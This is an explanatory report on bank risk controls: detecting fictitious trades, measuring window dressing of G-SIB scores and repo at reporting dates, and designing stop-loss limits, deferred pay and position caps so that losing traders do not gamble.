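Independent confirmation is the basic defence against fictitious trades. Staff outside the trading desk contact the other party without using details or paperwork supplied by the trader. The Treasurer describes how John Rusnak, a currency trader at the US bank Allfirst, avoided this check by inventing pairs of options whose premiums cancelled out. He persuaded the operations staff that they didn't need to confirm trades with no net payment. The false options seemed to protect the bank against losses on Rusnak's real positions, so they also lowered its reported VaR.

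Allfirst's loss of US$691 million came to light in 2002. The year before, an internal audit had checked only one of Rusnak's 63 outstanding option trades, about half of which were false. A random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one false trade.

Trades between a bank's own desks need a different check because no outside party confirms them. Every internal trade should appear on both desks' books, so the bank's internal positions should add up to zero. NAB's one-sided trades would have failed this check on the first day, and the bank could have run it without knowing how to value currency options.

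Neither check would reliably catch an entry that a trader reverses before the checks begin. To catch one, control staff can copy the desk's positions and prices at an unannounced time, even if the false entry is not in the system then. If staff at NAB had copied the records at 11 a.m. and worked back through the morning's genuine trades, the result would not have matched the previous day's reported position and profit. A log that traders cannot edit, listing every trade they cancel, would also have exposed the pattern. At Allfirst, Rusnak adjusted the reported figures with late-day trades, which the bank could have caught by checking whether they appeared in the next day's trading records.

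These checks can reveal hidden positions, but NAB also needed to act on the breaches that its managers already knew about. According to *NAB releases Apra report*, the bank had no formal policy for limit breaches, and it was unclear who could force a desk to reduce its risk. *Corporate Governance Failure And Its Impact On National Australia Bank's Performance* (Thomson and Jain, 2006) explains that NAB had to introduce two kinds of limits before the desk could reopen: "hard" limits, which were mandatory, and "soft" limits, which triggered a defined response. APRA also withdrew its approval for the bank's internal model, so NAB had to hold about A$450 million more capital. The desk reopened in May 2005, more than a year after the losses came to light.

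## Comparing reporting dates with the days around them

National Australia Bank's traders altered the previous day's figures in the hour before the morning checks. A bank can get a similar result without a false entry by shrinking its positions for a reporting date and rebuilding them afterwards, a practice called window dressing. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, trace complaints about it back to the years after the American Civil War. The evidence for window dressing is stronger than the evidence that banks understate VaR, because a reviewer can compare a bank's positions on the reporting date with its positions on other dates, and then with other banks' positions on the same dates.

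### A fall, a rebound and a comparison

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of short-term loans to other financial firms in early December, €78 billion on December 31 and €99 billion in mid-January. Its lending fell by 22%, then recovered almost completely within two weeks. If the bank had decided to take less risk, its lending would have stayed low in January.

The rebound shows that the fall was temporary, but not why it happened. Business slows over the holidays, so the reviewer also needs to compare the bank with others that face the same holidays but gain nothing from reporting a low figure. If lending at those banks fell by 8%, 14 percentage points of the first bank's fall remain unexplained.

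Even that gap could reflect a lasting difference between the banks, such as customers who close their books in December. The reviewer can check by repeating the comparison for years before the rule existed. If the gap was already 14 points then, the rule did not cause it. If it was only 2 points, the rule probably accounts for the other 12. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

### What a low year-end score is worth

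The most closely studied reporting date is the one that sets extra capital for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. Each year the Basel Committee gives the largest banks a score. It takes a bank's share of the activity of all the banks in its sample, for each of 13 indicators, and combines the shares using fixed weights:

score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × the bank's amount ÷ the amount at all banks in the sample)

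Total exposures have a weight of 20%, while cross-border claims and cross-border liabilities have 10% each. Most other indicators, including over-the-counter derivatives, have 6.67%. These derivatives are contracts that banks agree directly with customers or each other instead of on an exchange, and the indicator uses their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments. A bank with 5% of the sample's derivatives therefore gets 10,000 × 0.0667 × 0.05, or about 33 points, for that indicator.

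A bank that scores at least 130 is normally a G-SIB. Its surcharge is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more:

| Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

About 87% of the score comes from indicators that banks report as of the last day of their financial year. The other indicators, such as payments, cover activity over the whole year.

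An invented bank has risk-weighted assets of €400 billion and a score of 236 on an ordinary day. It has 5% of the sample's derivatives and 3% of the sample's lending to other financial firms. On December 31 it cuts both by a fifth, which lowers its score by about 6 points for derivatives and 4 for lending. The new score of 226 reduces its surcharge from 1.5% to 1.0%. This lowers its capital requirement by €2 billion for a year, even though the bank rebuilds its positions on the next business day. In practice a bank would need several days to shrink a derivatives book that much, but the reduction in required capital would be the same.

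A bank's saving from cutting its positions depends partly on what other banks do, because each indicator measures the bank's share of a total. If every bank cut its positions by a fifth, no score would change. A bank that keeps its positions steady while others cut theirs gets a higher score, so, as Garcia and colleagues point out, window dressing by some banks gives the rest a reason to do the same.

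### Banks just below a score boundary

A bank that scores 280 would have to lose more than 50 points to reach a lower surcharge, so a small cut at year-end wouldn't help it. In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) used this difference in incentives to separate the effect of the surcharge from everything else that happens in December. They had confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which together held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives.

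Naylor and colleagues put 15 banks in a "just below" group because their scores were usually no more than 40 points below a boundary. The other 55 banks were above a boundary or far from one. The invented bank would belong to the first group because its reported score is 226, although its ordinary score is 236. They then compared the two groups before and after 2016, when regulators began to phase in the surcharges.

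Before 2016, derivatives fell by about 5% at year-end in both groups, compared with the quarter-ends on either side. Afterwards the fall stayed about the same in the group of 55 banks, but in the group of 15 it grew to more than 20% in 2019 and was still nearly 15% in 2020 and 2021. After controlling for size, capital, type of business and country, the surcharge made the fall an estimated 8 percentage points larger at banks just below a boundary, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 14 points.

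The 15 banks held derivatives with a face value of €351 trillion in mid-2022, and 8% of that is about €28 trillion. Naylor and colleagues round this to €30 trillion and attribute about half of the total year-end fall to the surcharge. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a shorter account of the study, puts the effect at 3% to 5% of global activity. Face value greatly exceeds what banks could lose on these contracts, so the estimate does not mean that banks shed €30 trillion of risk.

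The estimates in trillions of euros may also be too high. The formula printed in the paper adds the fall from September to December to the rise from December to March, then divides by the average of September and March. A bank whose derivatives go from 100 to 90 and back to 100 therefore gets a result of 20%, although they fell by only 10%. If the paper's results use this formula, the true effect would be about €14 trillion, or 2% of global activity. But a note to one of the charts says a result of −100% means that activity doubled, which fits an ordinary percentage change, so the error may be only in the printed formula. An error in the results themselves would not affect the finding that the surcharge explains around half of the fall, since both amounts would shrink by the same proportion.

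The two groups also differ in more than their distance from a boundary. Eleven of the 15 banks were G-SIBs in at least one year, compared with 13 of the other 55, and G-SIBs do more of the kind of trading that a bank can cut quickly. To allow for this, the researchers let the behaviour of banks bound by the G-SIB surcharge, and of banks with large trading books, change after 2016 regardless of their scores. The estimate was 6 points for banks with more than €400 billion of assets and 11 points for those with more than €800 billion.

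Year by year, the gap between the groups is statistically significant only in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It was about 5 points in 2020 and 2021. Naylor and colleagues suggest that this is because they kept each bank in the same group throughout, even though fewer of the 15 were just below a boundary by 2021. Keeping the groups fixed would also make their main estimate too low.

Landing just below a boundary year after year is what we would expect from banks that are aiming for it. A bank that shrank for some other reason would be about as likely to end up just above the boundary as just below it. The pattern therefore suggests window dressing, even if the researchers chose the groups using scores that window dressing had already lowered.

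Banks that had reported scores just above a boundary in the past tended to shrink less, even though banks whose ordinary scores put them slightly above a boundary might seem to have the same incentive. Naylor and colleagues think these banks may expect supervisors to use their judgement and keep them in the higher band anyway. The rules make it easier for supervisors to move a bank up than down.

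### EU banks that avoided a higher surcharge

Garcia and colleagues asked how many banks would have faced a higher surcharge if their scores had come from another time of year. They estimated quarterly scores for 166 banks in the European Union from the end of 2014 to early 2020, using supervisory data and matching items in the banks' regular reports to the official indicators.

Scores fell at year-end by about 5 points across the sample and by nearly 20 points at G-SIBs. At some G-SIBs they fell by more than 70 points, most of the width of a band. Without these falls, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements. Three of them avoided G-SIB status in at least one year, and ten stayed in a lower band. Several banks dropped into a lower band at consecutive year-ends, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

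The researchers estimate that the 13 banks together saved more than €31 billion of capital a year, or about €2.4 billion each. That is 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets.

The count of 13 depends on assumptions about banks outside the EU, because each score is a share of worldwide activity. If those banks also shrank in December, the EU banks' shares fell by less than their balance sheets did. Garcia and colleagues tried different assumptions, including that window dressing is widespread outside the EU, and still found several EU G-SIBs moving into a lower band. The estimates could also be too low, because they compare year-end with other quarter-ends, when banks may be window dressing to meet other rules.

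G-SIBs with little capital above their requirements shrank more than better-capitalised ones. This fits Begley and colleagues' argument about VaR, but the evidence here doesn't depend on a single crisis.

The study also shows why the reviewer has to choose a comparison group separately for each measure. Banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover a month of withdrawals under stress, and the liquidity coverage ratio compares the two amounts. At year-end the ratio rose by about 15 percentage points at G-SIBs and other banks that report G-SIB data, but by as much as 30 points at the rest. A bank with nothing to gain from a lower G-SIB score may still want to look more liquid on December 31, so it would be a poor comparison for a reviewer studying liquidity.

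### Whether customers explain the fall

Banks might shrink in December because of their customers' decisions. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kotomin and Winters, who argued that customers prefer to hold cash at the end of the year and that bank balance sheets shrink in response. Under this explanation, customers are making their own accounts look better, and the bank isn't shrinking on purpose.

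That could explain the 5% fall in derivatives in both of Naylor and colleagues' groups before 2016. It explains the later changes less well, since customers have no obvious reason to leave a bank because its score is 225 instead of 280, or to start doing so in the year the surcharges began. A rival explanation would need a cause that affected banks just below a boundary more than others, only at year-end and only after 2016.

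The difference does not seem to come even partly from customers moving their business from banks that were shrinking to banks that were not. Such moves would have made year-end falls at the other 55 banks smaller after 2016, but those falls stayed about the same.

Another comparison is between banks that have similar customers but face different rules. Some G-SIBs are also subject to a surcharge for their domestic importance, and only the higher of the domestic and G-SIB surcharges applies. A bank whose domestic surcharge is higher can't reduce its capital requirement by lowering its G-SIB score. Garcia and colleagues found that EU G-SIBs with a higher domestic surcharge behaved no differently at year-end from other banks that report G-SIB data, whereas the remaining G-SIBs shrank more.

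The most direct answer comes from daily data on repo, a form of short-term borrowing. Bassi, Behn and colleagues, whose work Naylor and colleagues describe, studied six G-SIBs over the last four days of the year. The three banks close to a score boundary cut the repo positions that appeared on their balance sheets, which count towards the score, but maintained those that did not appear there. The three banks further away maintained both. Customers who wanted cash would have had little reason to care how the bank accounted for each contract. However, the study covers only six banks and its data begin after the surcharge did, so this result mainly adds to the larger study.

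### Repo at quarter-ends

In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. The deal works as a loan with the security as collateral. Large banks borrow and lend in this market at the same time, earning a thin margin on a lot of assets. Letting the contracts lapse for one night costs little and makes the balance sheet much smaller, which is why researchers find the sharpest falls on reporting dates in repos.

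The incentive at quarter-ends comes mainly from the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, whatever their risk. A bank with €40 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4.0%. If it lets €100 billion of repo lapse on the reporting date, it reports 4.4%.

Munyan found in a 2017 study, cited by Naylor and colleagues, that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from the US repo market at each quarter-end. The effects spread to bond markets and to money market funds, which lend heavily through repo and have to put their cash elsewhere overnight.

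Differences between countries' rules help identify the cause. EU banks could calculate the leverage ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while banks in some other countries had to average their daily positions. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022), also cited by Naylor and colleagues, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. If customers or the calendar caused these withdrawals, their size should not depend on how each country calculates the ratio.

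Quarterly data can also understate how far repo falls at year-end. Bassi and colleagues estimate that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 12.5% just before an ordinary quarter-end and by 25% at year-end. Suppose a bank's repo volume is normally €100 billion. A reviewer with only quarter-end figures sees €87.5 billion in September and €75 billion in December, and calculates a fall of 14% instead of 25%. This may be one reason that Naylor and colleagues' estimate for repo, that the surcharge made the year-end fall 13 percentage points larger, is only marginally significant.

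Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, used repo more aggressively. A borrower normally keeps the securities in a repo on its balance sheet, because it has promised to buy them back. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and relied on the extra 5% to account for the deal as a sale, a practice known as Repo 105. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so its assets and debts looked smaller at the end of the quarter. A few days later it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

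Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that Repo 105 removed about $39 billion from the balance sheet at the end of November 2007, $49 billion at the end of February 2008 and $50 billion at the end of May. In May this let Lehman report assets, after some exclusions, of 12.1 times its equity instead of 13.9 times. Lehman used these deals, which cost more than ordinary repo, to reassure investors and rating agencies that it was cutting its debts. It had no G-SIB score to lower because the framework did not exist yet.

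The foreign banks in Munyan's study actually had smaller positions on the reporting date, whereas Lehman had promised to buy its securities back. Comparing the reporting date with the days before and after would reveal the temporary fall in either case, but a reviewer would need the contracts to distinguish the two.

### Replacing the year-end figure with an average

An average over many dates makes window dressing more expensive. The invented bank can take 10 points off its ordinary score of 236 on any day it chooses, and it needs an average below 230. It therefore has to shrink on more than 60% of the days that count:

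| Figures used for the score | Days on which the bank must shrink |
|---|---|
| Year-end only | 1 |
| Average of 4 quarter-ends | 3 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 8 |
| Average of 250 trading days | 151 |

A bank that keeps its positions smaller on 151 days a year gives up a good deal of business and is less important to the financial system on those days, so it would at least partly deserve the lower surcharge.

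According to Garcia and colleagues, a study by Allen and Saunders found that US banks in the late 1970s and the 1980s undid much of their window dressing of capital ratios once regulators relied more on quarterly averages. Aldasoro and colleagues' comparison of EU banks with banks elsewhere also suggests that using averages reduces window dressing.

In 2019 the Basel Committee began requiring banks to disclose daily averages for repo and similar deals in their leverage ratios, but it kept year-end figures for the G-SIB score. It proposed changing this in a March 2024 consultation, *Global systemically important banks* (Basel Committee, 2024), released alongside Naylor and colleagues' study. According to Naylor and colleagues, banks would calculate the score's indicators from averages over the reporting year. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on October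 16, 2026, together with a new consultation on the wider scoring method.

Reporting more often costs banks money, and regulators are also considering which banks should have to report at all. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) describes a change that would raise a reporting threshold from €200 billion of exposures to €350 billion. This could exempt 24 banks, cutting the pool of additional reporting banks by 60%. Smaller banks matter less to the financial system, but they include many of the banks with nothing to gain from a lower score. Supervisors would need another source of data on them to repeat Naylor and colleagues' comparison.

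The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would replace most December 31 figures with averages over the calendar year. G-SIBs would average daily values for on-balance-sheet loans to other financial firms and borrowing from them. They would average month-end values for the related off-balance-sheet items, their own outstanding securities and the assets they hold in custody for clients. US banks already calculate total exposures from fourth-quarter averages, using daily values for items on the balance sheet.

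Banks argue for monthly instead of daily averages mainly because daily figures cost more to produce. A global bank has to combine its subsidiaries' figures and remove the deals between them. Much of this work follows a monthly accounting cycle, so a daily figure may require new systems or rough estimates. The argument is strongest for items that change slowly, such as a bank's outstanding bonds, where daily values would add little. It is weak for short-term lending and borrowing, which a bank can cut on the last day of each month and restore the next day. With month-end averaging, the bank in the table can still get its lower surcharge by shrinking on 8 days a year.

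A supervisor could keep the cost down and remove much of this opportunity by choosing 12 dates at random after the year ends. The bank would have to keep enough records to reconstruct its figures for any date but would not have to calculate a score every day.

The Federal Reserve also proposes narrower score bands for the method that usually determines US banks' surcharges. This would reduce the reward for crossing each boundary but put more banks close to one. Suppose the bands narrowed from 100 points to 20, and the surcharge steps shrank from 0.5% to 0.1%. The invented bank would save €400 million by cutting its score from 236 to 226, instead of €2 billion. But if scores were spread evenly, a 10-point cut would take half of all banks across a boundary instead of a tenth, so the average reward would be the same as before. Narrower bands would prevent a one-point change from costing a bank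 billions, but they wouldn't make the cut itself expensive, as averaging would.

The proposal was not yet final at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that the agency expected to finish the surcharge rule shortly, but gave no date. CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese report on the same hearing, reports that the Federal Reserve aims to finish its main bank capital rules by the end of the year, along with the surcharge changes.

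The proposal to introduce averaging would also divide most of the fixed multipliers in the US method by 1.2, which lowers those parts of the score by about 17% even if banks change nothing. A fall in US scores after the change would therefore not show that averaging had worked. A better test is whether banks just below a boundary still shrink more than other banks in late December. For the items that banks report from month-end values, the reviewer should also check whether 12 smaller falls, one at each month-end, have replaced the December fall.

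## Setting loss limits that do not reward gambling

A trader who is losing money may take extra risk in the hope of winning it back. This is more dangerous than a bank shrinking its positions for a reporting date and restoring them within days. Banks set stop-loss limits partly to prevent such gambling. Whether a limit works depends on the consequences for a trader who reaches it, and on whether the bank can still sell the position at that point.

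### A trader who is down 8

Suppose a trader has lost $8 million this year, with a few days left. If the loss reaches $10 million, the bank closes the trader's positions and dismisses the trader. The trader earns 10% of any profit at year-end and nothing for a loss. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

The trader can play safe and finish the year down 8, or bet on a central bank decision due overnight. The bet wins 15 with a probability of 0.3 and loses 15 otherwise, so its expected value to the bank is negative:

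0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 15 = −6

If the bet wins, the trader finishes the year up 7 and earns a bonus of 0.7. If it loses, the trader earns no bonus, the same as if they had played safe. The bet's expected bonus is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

The trader could also lose the job. If keeping it is worth 1, playing safe is worth 1 and the bet is worth 0.3 × (0.7 + 1) = 0.51, so the trader should play safe. The two choices are equally good when the job is worth 0.3, and below that the bet is better. A limit that makes one trader cautious can therefore make another reckless if that trader already has an offer from a competitor or expects to lose the job in January anyway.

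If the bank closes positions at the limit but keeps the trader on, the bet is worth 1.21 to the trader and playing safe is worth 1, so the trader does better by betting. Closing the positions then protects the bank only if it stops the loss in time, which it cannot do with an overnight bet. A losing bet takes the trader from −8 to −23, which is 13 past the limit of −10. The bank bears that extra loss, and the trader is no worse off than at −10.

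If prices moved gradually, the bank could close the position after a further loss of 2. Even on a fair bet, the trader would have only a 2 in 17 chance of gaining 15 before losing 2, and the expected bonus would drop to about 0.08. A trader who wants to gamble therefore has a reason to prefer positions whose prices can jump, such as those held over a weekend or an election.

### What the models assume

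*Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management* (Hodder and Jackwerth, 2004) models a hedge fund manager in a similar position. The manager dislikes risk, owns 10% of the fund, charges the other investors 2% a year and takes 20% of any gain above the high-water mark, which is roughly the fund's previous peak. The fund closes if its value falls to half of that mark. The manager decides about once a day how much to put into a risky investment, borrowing if necessary.

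Without the 20% fee and the threat of closure, the manager would always hold risky investments worth twice the fund's value. With the fee, the manager takes very large risks below the high-water mark and very little risk just above it, to lock in the fee. Near the closure level, risk-taking depends on how much the manager loses if the fund closes. Hodder and Jackwerth find that even a fairly small penalty for reaching that level greatly reduces risk-taking near it.

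The fund's value can also drop past the closure level between one trading date and the next. Many models rule this out by assuming continuous trading, so that a manager always has time to sell. The manager in Hodder and Jackwerth's model bears a tenth of the extra loss through the ownership stake, while the trader in the example bears none.

A later version of the model supports the opposite conclusion. In *Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management* (2006), Jackwerth and Hodder let the manager decide when to shut the fund, which they consider the most realistic assumption. The manager then takes more risk as the fund gets closer to shutting, even when planning several years ahead. This fits the example, because managers who are close to leaving by choice lose little by being forced out.

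*Value-at-risk-based risk management* models a risk-averse investor with no bonus or job at stake. The investor trades continuously in a market where insurance against every outcome has a known price, and must keep the chance of finishing below a set floor to, say, 1%. The investor leaves the worst 1% of outcomes uninsured because they cost the most to insure. The investor's positions differ most from normal when it is still unclear whether wealth will end above or below the floor. The investor then holds a large amount of shares, which pays off well if markets recover and badly if they don't.

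Unlike Armstrong and Brigo's result, this one does not require a trader who is indifferent to very large losses. Both results depend on a limit that applies only once, whereas a bank with a stop-loss limit would step in as losses grew. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add sudden price jumps to the model and find that the investor moves towards insuring against all losses, which reduces the problem. In the example, jumps make the problem worse because the trader is betting with the bank's money.

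### Traders who chased their losses

The models allow either response, so we need evidence of how traders behave in practice. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied futures traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. Traders who had lost money in the morning were about 15% more likely, in relative terms, to take above-average risk in the afternoon (for example, on 53% of afternoons rather than 46%). They traded for their own accounts, so they were not shifting losses onto an employer. More likely, they wanted to get back to even by the end of the day.

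In *The Effects Of Institutional Risk Control On Trader Behavior*, Garvey and Wu (2008) studied stock traders who used a US securities firm's money. The firm made them close all positions by the end of each day, so they could not carry a loss overnight in the hope of a recovery. It also warned them in training about holding losing trades, had a manager watch them and employed a psychologist on site. The traders still held losing trades significantly longer than winning ones. The gap widened through the day and was largest just before the deadline, when their results also got worse.

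The firm controlled traders' exit prices much more tightly than the size of their trades, and the gap between how long traders held losing and winning trades was wider on larger trades. Garvey and Wu conclude that traders take more risk where control is weaker. Large positions take longer to sell, but that should lengthen winning trades as well as losing ones. However, *Loss averse preferences performance and career* cites a study by Locke and Mann, who saw that professional traders also held losing trades longer but found no evidence that this reduced their profits.

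The most direct evidence about loss limits comes from people trading their own money. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) used records of 187,521 customers of an online broker between 2013 and 2015. Most trades were bets on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money, and half of them lasted less than four hours. The broker required customers to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every trade, and the trade closed automatically if the price reached either one. Customers could change the limits at any time before that.

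Customers most often planned to accept a smaller loss than the gain they were aiming for. When a trade started losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When a trade was winning, they usually closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. After allowing for borrowing, the median trade opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit. Fewer than 40% of trades ended in a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

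Customers might have learned something about the market that justified the change, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments in which there was nothing to learn. Participants could repeatedly bet 50 cents on a fair coin toss and stop whenever they liked. More than 80% of plans made in advance were to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. Participants who were free to decide as they went stopped sooner after gains than after losses.

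One group set limits that they could later ignore. Most ignored their limits and chased their losses, yet they had been as willing to start betting as people whose limits were binding. A limit that people can move may therefore encourage them to take a risk without protecting them from it. A bank could have the same problem if it routinely extends stop-loss limits on request, or if its managers sign off every breach, as they did at National Australia Bank.

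### Professionals who cut their risk

Large investment funds often respond to losses in the opposite way. O'Connell and Teo (2009), in *Institutional Investors, Past Performance, and Dynamic Loss Aversion*, reconstructed the daily currency positions of 512 funds from custody records for 1995 to 2002. The funds cut risk sharply after losses and raised it slightly after gains. The difference was larger among older and more experienced funds, and towards the end of the year, when a loss soon becomes part of a manager's published record.

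O'Connell and Teo concluded that stop-loss rules could explain little of the cuts, because funds also reacted to small losses. That argument applies to a single limit set at a large loss, but not to a rule that trims positions from the first small loss, which would produce the pattern they found. If such a rule applied to a fund's total loss, however, a loss in one currency should also have led the fund to cut its positions in others, and O'Connell and Teo found no sign of that.

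Over longer periods the evidence is less reassuring. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) examines confidential US regulatory filings from 2013 to 2022. Funds below their high-water mark at mid-year had more volatile returns in the second half than other funds. The standard deviation of their monthly returns was 0.2 percentage points higher, a small difference compared with the average of 4%. Both the best and the worst performers raised their risk relative to other funds. Earlier studies using commercial databases disagree about whether poor performers do this, perhaps partly because funds choose what to report to those databases.

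Gadgil and Andrews found that funds whose investors could withdraw easily raised risk more after poor results, so the fear of losing clients and having to close did not make them careful. Clients who leave at the end of the year react only to the result. Funds that borrowed raised risk less, possibly because lenders can demand more collateral or impose their own limits while the fund still has money left.

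Bodnaruk and Simonov (2016), in *Loss-Averse Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors*, used a survey to measure how much mutual fund managers disliked losses. Those who disliked losses more chose portfolios with less risk of a large loss, but they also increased their risk more after poor results. A bank therefore cannot assume that a trader who is usually careful will stay careful near a limit.

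### Drawdown rules at multi-manager hedge funds

Multi-manager hedge funds apply loss limits more strictly than almost anyone else. These firms divide their money among many independent teams and limit each team's drawdown, its loss from its previous peak. Advisor Perspectives' *Citadel and Its Peers Are Piling Into the Same Trades* (2023) reports that a manager who loses even a few percent generally has to reduce positions or sell them all. A trading newsletter by youngandcalculated, in *Quant Enthusiasts*, says a 5% drawdown ends careers.

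The firms enforce these limits. In March 2025, during a sharp fall in technology shares, Millennium was liquidating a $1 billion portfolio run by one of its more than 340 teams, according to The Star's *Multi-strategy hedge funds’ haven appeal tested amid trade war* (2025). Hedgeweek's *Multi strats troubled by Trump trade war* reports that Balyasny had to close out several managers around the same time.

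These cases show what happens at the limit but not how managers behaved just before reaching it. The firms' steady returns suggest that their rules have not caused ruinous gambling, but one team's last bet would barely affect the combined returns of hundreds of teams. A critic quoted in Investor Strategy News' *The ‘moral hazard machines’ that (could) make the market more volatile* argues that these firms expect managers to take as much risk as they can, since the firm bears losses beyond the limit. But a manager with a highly paid job to protect has a strong reason to be careful, so either account could be right.

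None of this evidence comes from banks' own stop-loss limits. The people studied were futures traders using their own money, a securities firm's day traders, retail customers, experiment participants and fund managers. Banks know each desk's daily results, positions and loss limits, so they could test whether a desk that has used most of its loss limit takes more risk than other desks do on the same day. Until someone does, the case for any design rests on reasoning and evidence from these other settings.

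### Cutting risk in steps

A bank can reduce the risk a trader may take as losses build up, instead of leaving it unchanged until the trader hits a single limit and must stop trading. Suppose it halves the trader's maximum position at a loss of 5 and restores it when the loss falls below 5. The trader who is down 8 can now win only 7.5 on the overnight bet, which leaves a loss of 0.5 and no bonus. To earn a bonus, the trader would need a second win, at full size. The chance of two wins in a row is 9%, and the expected bonus falls from 0.21 to 0.13.

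Each step is still a small cliff that a trader may want to avoid. A smoother rule links the VaR limit to the room left under the loss limit. Here the bank caps one-day VaR at a quarter of that room:

| Loss so far | Room left | VaR limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 |

A single day's loss must then exceed four times VaR to take the trader past the limit. Desks already shrink their positions as they use up their VaR limits, so a falling VaR limit should reduce real risk, at least for risks that VaR measures.

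The main drawback is slower recovery. If a desk earns 8 a year with its full VaR limit, and profits rise and fall with the limit, it needs about two years instead of one to recover from a loss of 8. The bank also sells some good positions at bad prices. A spokesperson for LMR Partners, a multi-manager firm, says in *Hedge fund of the year* that the firm wants to take risk exactly when markets are disrupted. LMR occasionally moves a losing manager's positions into a central portfolio instead of selling them, so it can keep a trade it believes in without leaving the decision to the manager who most needs the trade to recover.

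Cutting risk automatically can also hurt the wider market. SUERF's *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales* gives the example of a fund that keeps its assets at five times its own capital. If the fund holds assets of 100 and loses 5%, it must sell 20 to return to that ratio. When many firms hold similar positions, one firm's sales can cause losses that force others to sell, as happened in 1998. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in February 2025 that multi-manager funds could rush to sell in this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Manager Hedge Funds Pose Risks, BOE's Bailey Says* (2025). Aviva Investors' *Could the proliferation of short-term leverage strategies be the next hidden challenge* (2026) raises a similar concern about stop-loss systems that many teams share. Smaller, earlier cuts spread out the selling but also make it more frequent.

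### Restarting the count

A bank has to decide when past losses stop counting towards the limit. If a limit of 10 resets every month, a trader can lose 9 a month, or 108 a year, without reaching it. A second limit on the whole year's loss prevents this. A fixed reset date also gives traders a deadline, and the traders Garvey and Wu studied held their losing trades longest just before their deadline. A rolling total for the past 20 trading days has no single deadline, although a trader can still see when a large loss is about to drop out of it.

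Restarting the bonus calculation is a separate decision. The usual argument for it is that a trader who is down 8 earns no bonus from ordinary business and so has little reason not to gamble. But a restart also increases the expected bonus from gambling. If the bonus counts only profits from today onward, the overnight bet has an expected bonus of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.21. The advantage of gambling over ordinary business shrinks only if ordinary business would earn more than 2.4 by year-end. A restart might therefore help in February, but would probably make the problem worse with only a few days left in the year.

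It also lets traders earn a bonus for recovering money they lost. A trader who loses 9 one year and makes 9 the next has earned the bank nothing, but receives a bonus of 0.9 if the first year's loss no longer counts.

Closing a losing position may itself discourage gambling. Heimer and colleagues cite work by Imas, who found that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. A bank could therefore close the position, settle the loss and let the trader begin again with a smaller limit. Imas's evidence comes from experiments, so the effect on a professional trader with a bonus at stake is uncertain.

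### Limiting position size

A limit on position size is the most direct protection against price jumps because it applies before any loss occurs. The bank can require positions to be small enough that a plausible overnight jump would not cost more than the room left under the loss limit. The trader who is down 8 has room for 2, so a bet that could lose 15 is not allowed. The largest allowed bet with equal possible gains and losses would win or lose 2, and winning it would not bring a bonus.

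This works whether the trader is gambling for a bonus, trying to win back losses or mistaken, so the bank does not need to know which. It also addresses the weakness Garvey and Wu found at the securities firm, where traders had strict rules about prices but could choose how much to trade.

The objection to limiting size is that traders need some freedom over it. A market-making desk cannot easily turn away a large client because the desk has had a bad week. Face value, the simplest measure of size, is a poor guide to risk, since $100 million of 30-year bonds can lose far more than $100 million of three-month bills. Measuring size by the worst loss in a wide range of jump scenarios accounts for that difference, and a cap on face value can limit losses from moves that the scenarios leave out.

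### Deferring pay

A bank can also give the trader more to lose by holding back part of earlier bonuses and cancelling it if the trader reaches the loss limit. In the example, the trader plays safe if the job and the deferred pay are together worth more than 0.3, so deferred pay of 0.4 would be enough even for a trader who places no value on the job. This fits Hodder and Jackwerth's finding that a fairly small penalty can greatly reduce risk-taking near closure.

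But cancelling the whole amount at the limit does little to deter a trader who has almost reached it, because the trader expects to lose the deferred pay anyway and loses no more of it at −23 than at −10. The bank can instead deduct 10% of any loss beyond the limit. The overnight bet then costs the trader 1.3 if it fails, so its expected cost is 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, which exceeds the expected bonus of 0.21. This works only if the trader has at least 1.3 of deferred pay, which a new recruit won't have. A competitor that hires the trader may also replace whatever pay the bank cancels.

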